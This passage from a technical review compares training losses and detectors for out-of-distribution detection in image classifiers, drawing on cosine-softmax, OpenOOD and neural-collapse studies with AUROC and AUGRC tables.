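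Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023), in *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, make a smaller change. They keep softmax and cross-entropy but compute each logit from an angle alone:

s_c = cos θ_c / T

with T = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.05 for CIFAR-100. Their OOD score divides the feature norm by a product of Mahalanobis distances, one from each block of the network. With a DenseNet, it had an average AUROC of 99.6% on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on CIFAR-100, and the network was as accurate as one trained with ordinary softmax.

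Noh and colleagues argue that the feature norm should be proportional to the probability that an image is ID. They write both the cosine logit and the class probability as fractions and match the denominators. The conclusion does not follow, because equal fractions can have different denominators, as 1/2 and 3/6 do. Haas and colleagues' argument about gradients is a better explanation, since it applies to any loss that does not depend on the feature norm.

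Noh and colleagues' results are also hard to compare with others, because they took the figures for other methods from earlier papers and their six OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 include the resized LSUN and TinyImageNet images that OpenOOD excludes. GRAM averages 99.2% in their CIFAR-10 table but got 71.7% on far-OOD data in the OpenOOD tests, which used a different network.

One experiment by Noh and colleagues suggests that cross-entropy training did little harm to most of the network. They took a DenseNet trained with ordinary softmax and retrained only its last block and classifier with the cosine version, for 20 epochs. Average AUROC was 99.7% on CIFAR-10 and 97.8% on CIFAR-100, close to the results of full cosine training. The earlier blocks, which also contribute to the score, kept their weights from ordinary softmax training. Noh and colleagues do not report the full score on an unmodified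 softmax network, so how much retraining the last block helped is unknown.

### Training methods in OpenOOD

Zhang and colleagues compared many training methods with cross-entropy training, and applied 20 post-hoc detectors to the networks trained with cross-entropy. The table shows near-OOD AUROC in per cent. RotPred keeps cross-entropy but also trains the network to recognise how far an image is rotated.

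| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 88.0 | 80.3 | 83.3 | 76.0 |
| Cross-entropy, best detector | 90.6 | 81.1 | 83.7 | 78.2 |
| LogitNorm | 92.3 | 78.5 | 82.7 | 74.6 |
| CIDER | 90.7 | 73.1 | 80.6 | 69.0 |
| RotPred | 92.7 | 76.4 | 81.6 | 76.5 |

On CIFAR-10, all three of the other training objectives at least match the best detector on a cross-entropy network, but none does on the other datasets. Choosing the best of 20 detectors separately for each dataset favors cross-entropy. Even so, plain MSP on the cross-entropy network also beats all three on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200.

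Other training methods compare better with cross-entropy on far-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, Generalized ODIN reached 85.7%, while the best detector on a cross-entropy network reached 82.9%. On ImageNet-200, NPOS, which like CIDER trains without a linear classifier, reached 94.5%, against 93.9% for cross-entropy with ASH. On ImageNet-1K, however, cross-entropy with ASH reached 95.7%, and no other training method exceeded 92.2%.

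The conditions still weren't equal. Zhang and colleagues used each method's official settings where they could, so training schedules differed. On ImageNet-1K, when no official network was available, they fine-tuned an existing cross-entropy network for 30 epochs with a small learning rate. A network fine-tuned this way with another loss starts from features shaped by cross-entropy, and the training may be too short to change them. The paper also reports no repeated runs for ImageNet-1K.

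Changes to training that keep the cross-entropy loss can affect detection as much as a new loss does. AugMix, which trains on mixtures of altered versions of an image, raised ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K from 78.2% to 82.2%. Altering the style of images, however, lowered MSP's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-200 by 2.3 points. If a paper introduces a new loss and a new augmentation together, it is therefore easy to credit the wrong one.

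Outlier exposure made an even larger difference on CIFAR-100, where near-OOD AUROC reached 88.3%, 8 points above MSP with plain cross-entropy. The additional images come from classes that don't appear in the OOD test sets, but many share a source with the test images, since TinyImageNet and the added classes are both parts of ImageNet. On ImageNet-200, near-OOD AUROC rose by only 1.5 points and far-OOD AUROC fell by 1.1.

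### Which detector suits which network

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) examined which of 22 detectors work best on a given network, rather than which loss is best. They trained VGG-13s from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20 groups, and TinyImageNet.

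The VGG-13s were trained with three methods. ConfidNet uses ordinary cross-entropy and adds a separate output for confidence. The DeVries method mixes the network's prediction with the true label during training, and Deep Gamblers lets the network abstain. Each combination of architecture and training method had five runs.

They divided the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups by their distance from the training data in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Their main measure, AUGRC, averages the risk of accepting a wrong prediction over all thresholds, so lower is better. They compared OOD images only with correctly classified ID images, so that flagging ordinary mistakes would not improve a detector's score. They then used rank tests to find groups of detectors statistically tied for the best result.

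For the VGG-13s, energy and the largest logit were among the best detectors on near-OOD data, while detectors based on feature geometry became more competitive on mid- and far-OOD data. This pattern was similar for all three training methods, but the exact set of best detectors differed. With Deep Gamblers, for example, Mahalanobis distance was also among the best on far-OOD data. For the transformers, the best detectors often measured how much of a feature vector lies outside the main directions of the ID features.

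Networks with similar measures of neural collapse also tended to rank the detectors similarly, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.70. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used this to predict a shortlist of good detectors from a network's collapse measurements alone. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13s and tested it on ResNet-18s. The table shows how far the best detector in each shortlist was from the best of all 22, in units of AUGRC:

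| Choice of detectors | Near | Mid | Far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Best fixed detector | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |

Compared with random shortlists, the reduction is 36% on near and mid data and 65% on far data. The paper emphasises the reduction of 55 to 80% compared with the best fixed detector, but a shortlist has about eight chances to include a good detector and a fixed choice has only one. On 47 ImageNet models and on the fine-tuned transformers, random shortlists did about as well as predicted ones, so the method seems to work mainly between similar convolutional networks.

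These experiments don't rank the training methods and leave out supervised contrastive training, but they do complicate the design of a fair test. If the best detector depends on the geometry a loss produces, using one detector for every loss favours whichever loss it works best with. It is reasonable to choose a detector for each loss if the candidate detectors and validation data are the same for all of them.

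### What "sub-optimal" can mean

Cross-entropy is sub-optimal in the weak sense that another loss beats it on at least one benchmark. On CIFAR-10, LogitNorm beat all 20 detectors that Zhang and colleagues applied to cross-entropy networks, by at least 1.7 points on near-OOD data and 3.3 points on far-OOD data. LogitNorm's standard deviations over three runs were below 0.1 points.

No method tested by Zhang and colleagues reliably beat cross-entropy across datasets, on both near-OOD and far-OOD data, with an equally careful choice of detector. They also report that no single method consistently won across their benchmarks.

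A narrower version of the strong claim holds. With MSP as the detector, LogitNorm and ELogitNorm both improved far-OOD detection on every ID dataset that Ding and colleagues tested. Someone who can only use softmax confidence therefore has a good reason to change the loss if far-OOD inputs are the main concern. The reason is weaker for someone who can choose any detector, because on far-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, an ordinary cross-entropy network with ASH beat ELogitNorm with MSP by 2.5 points without retraining.
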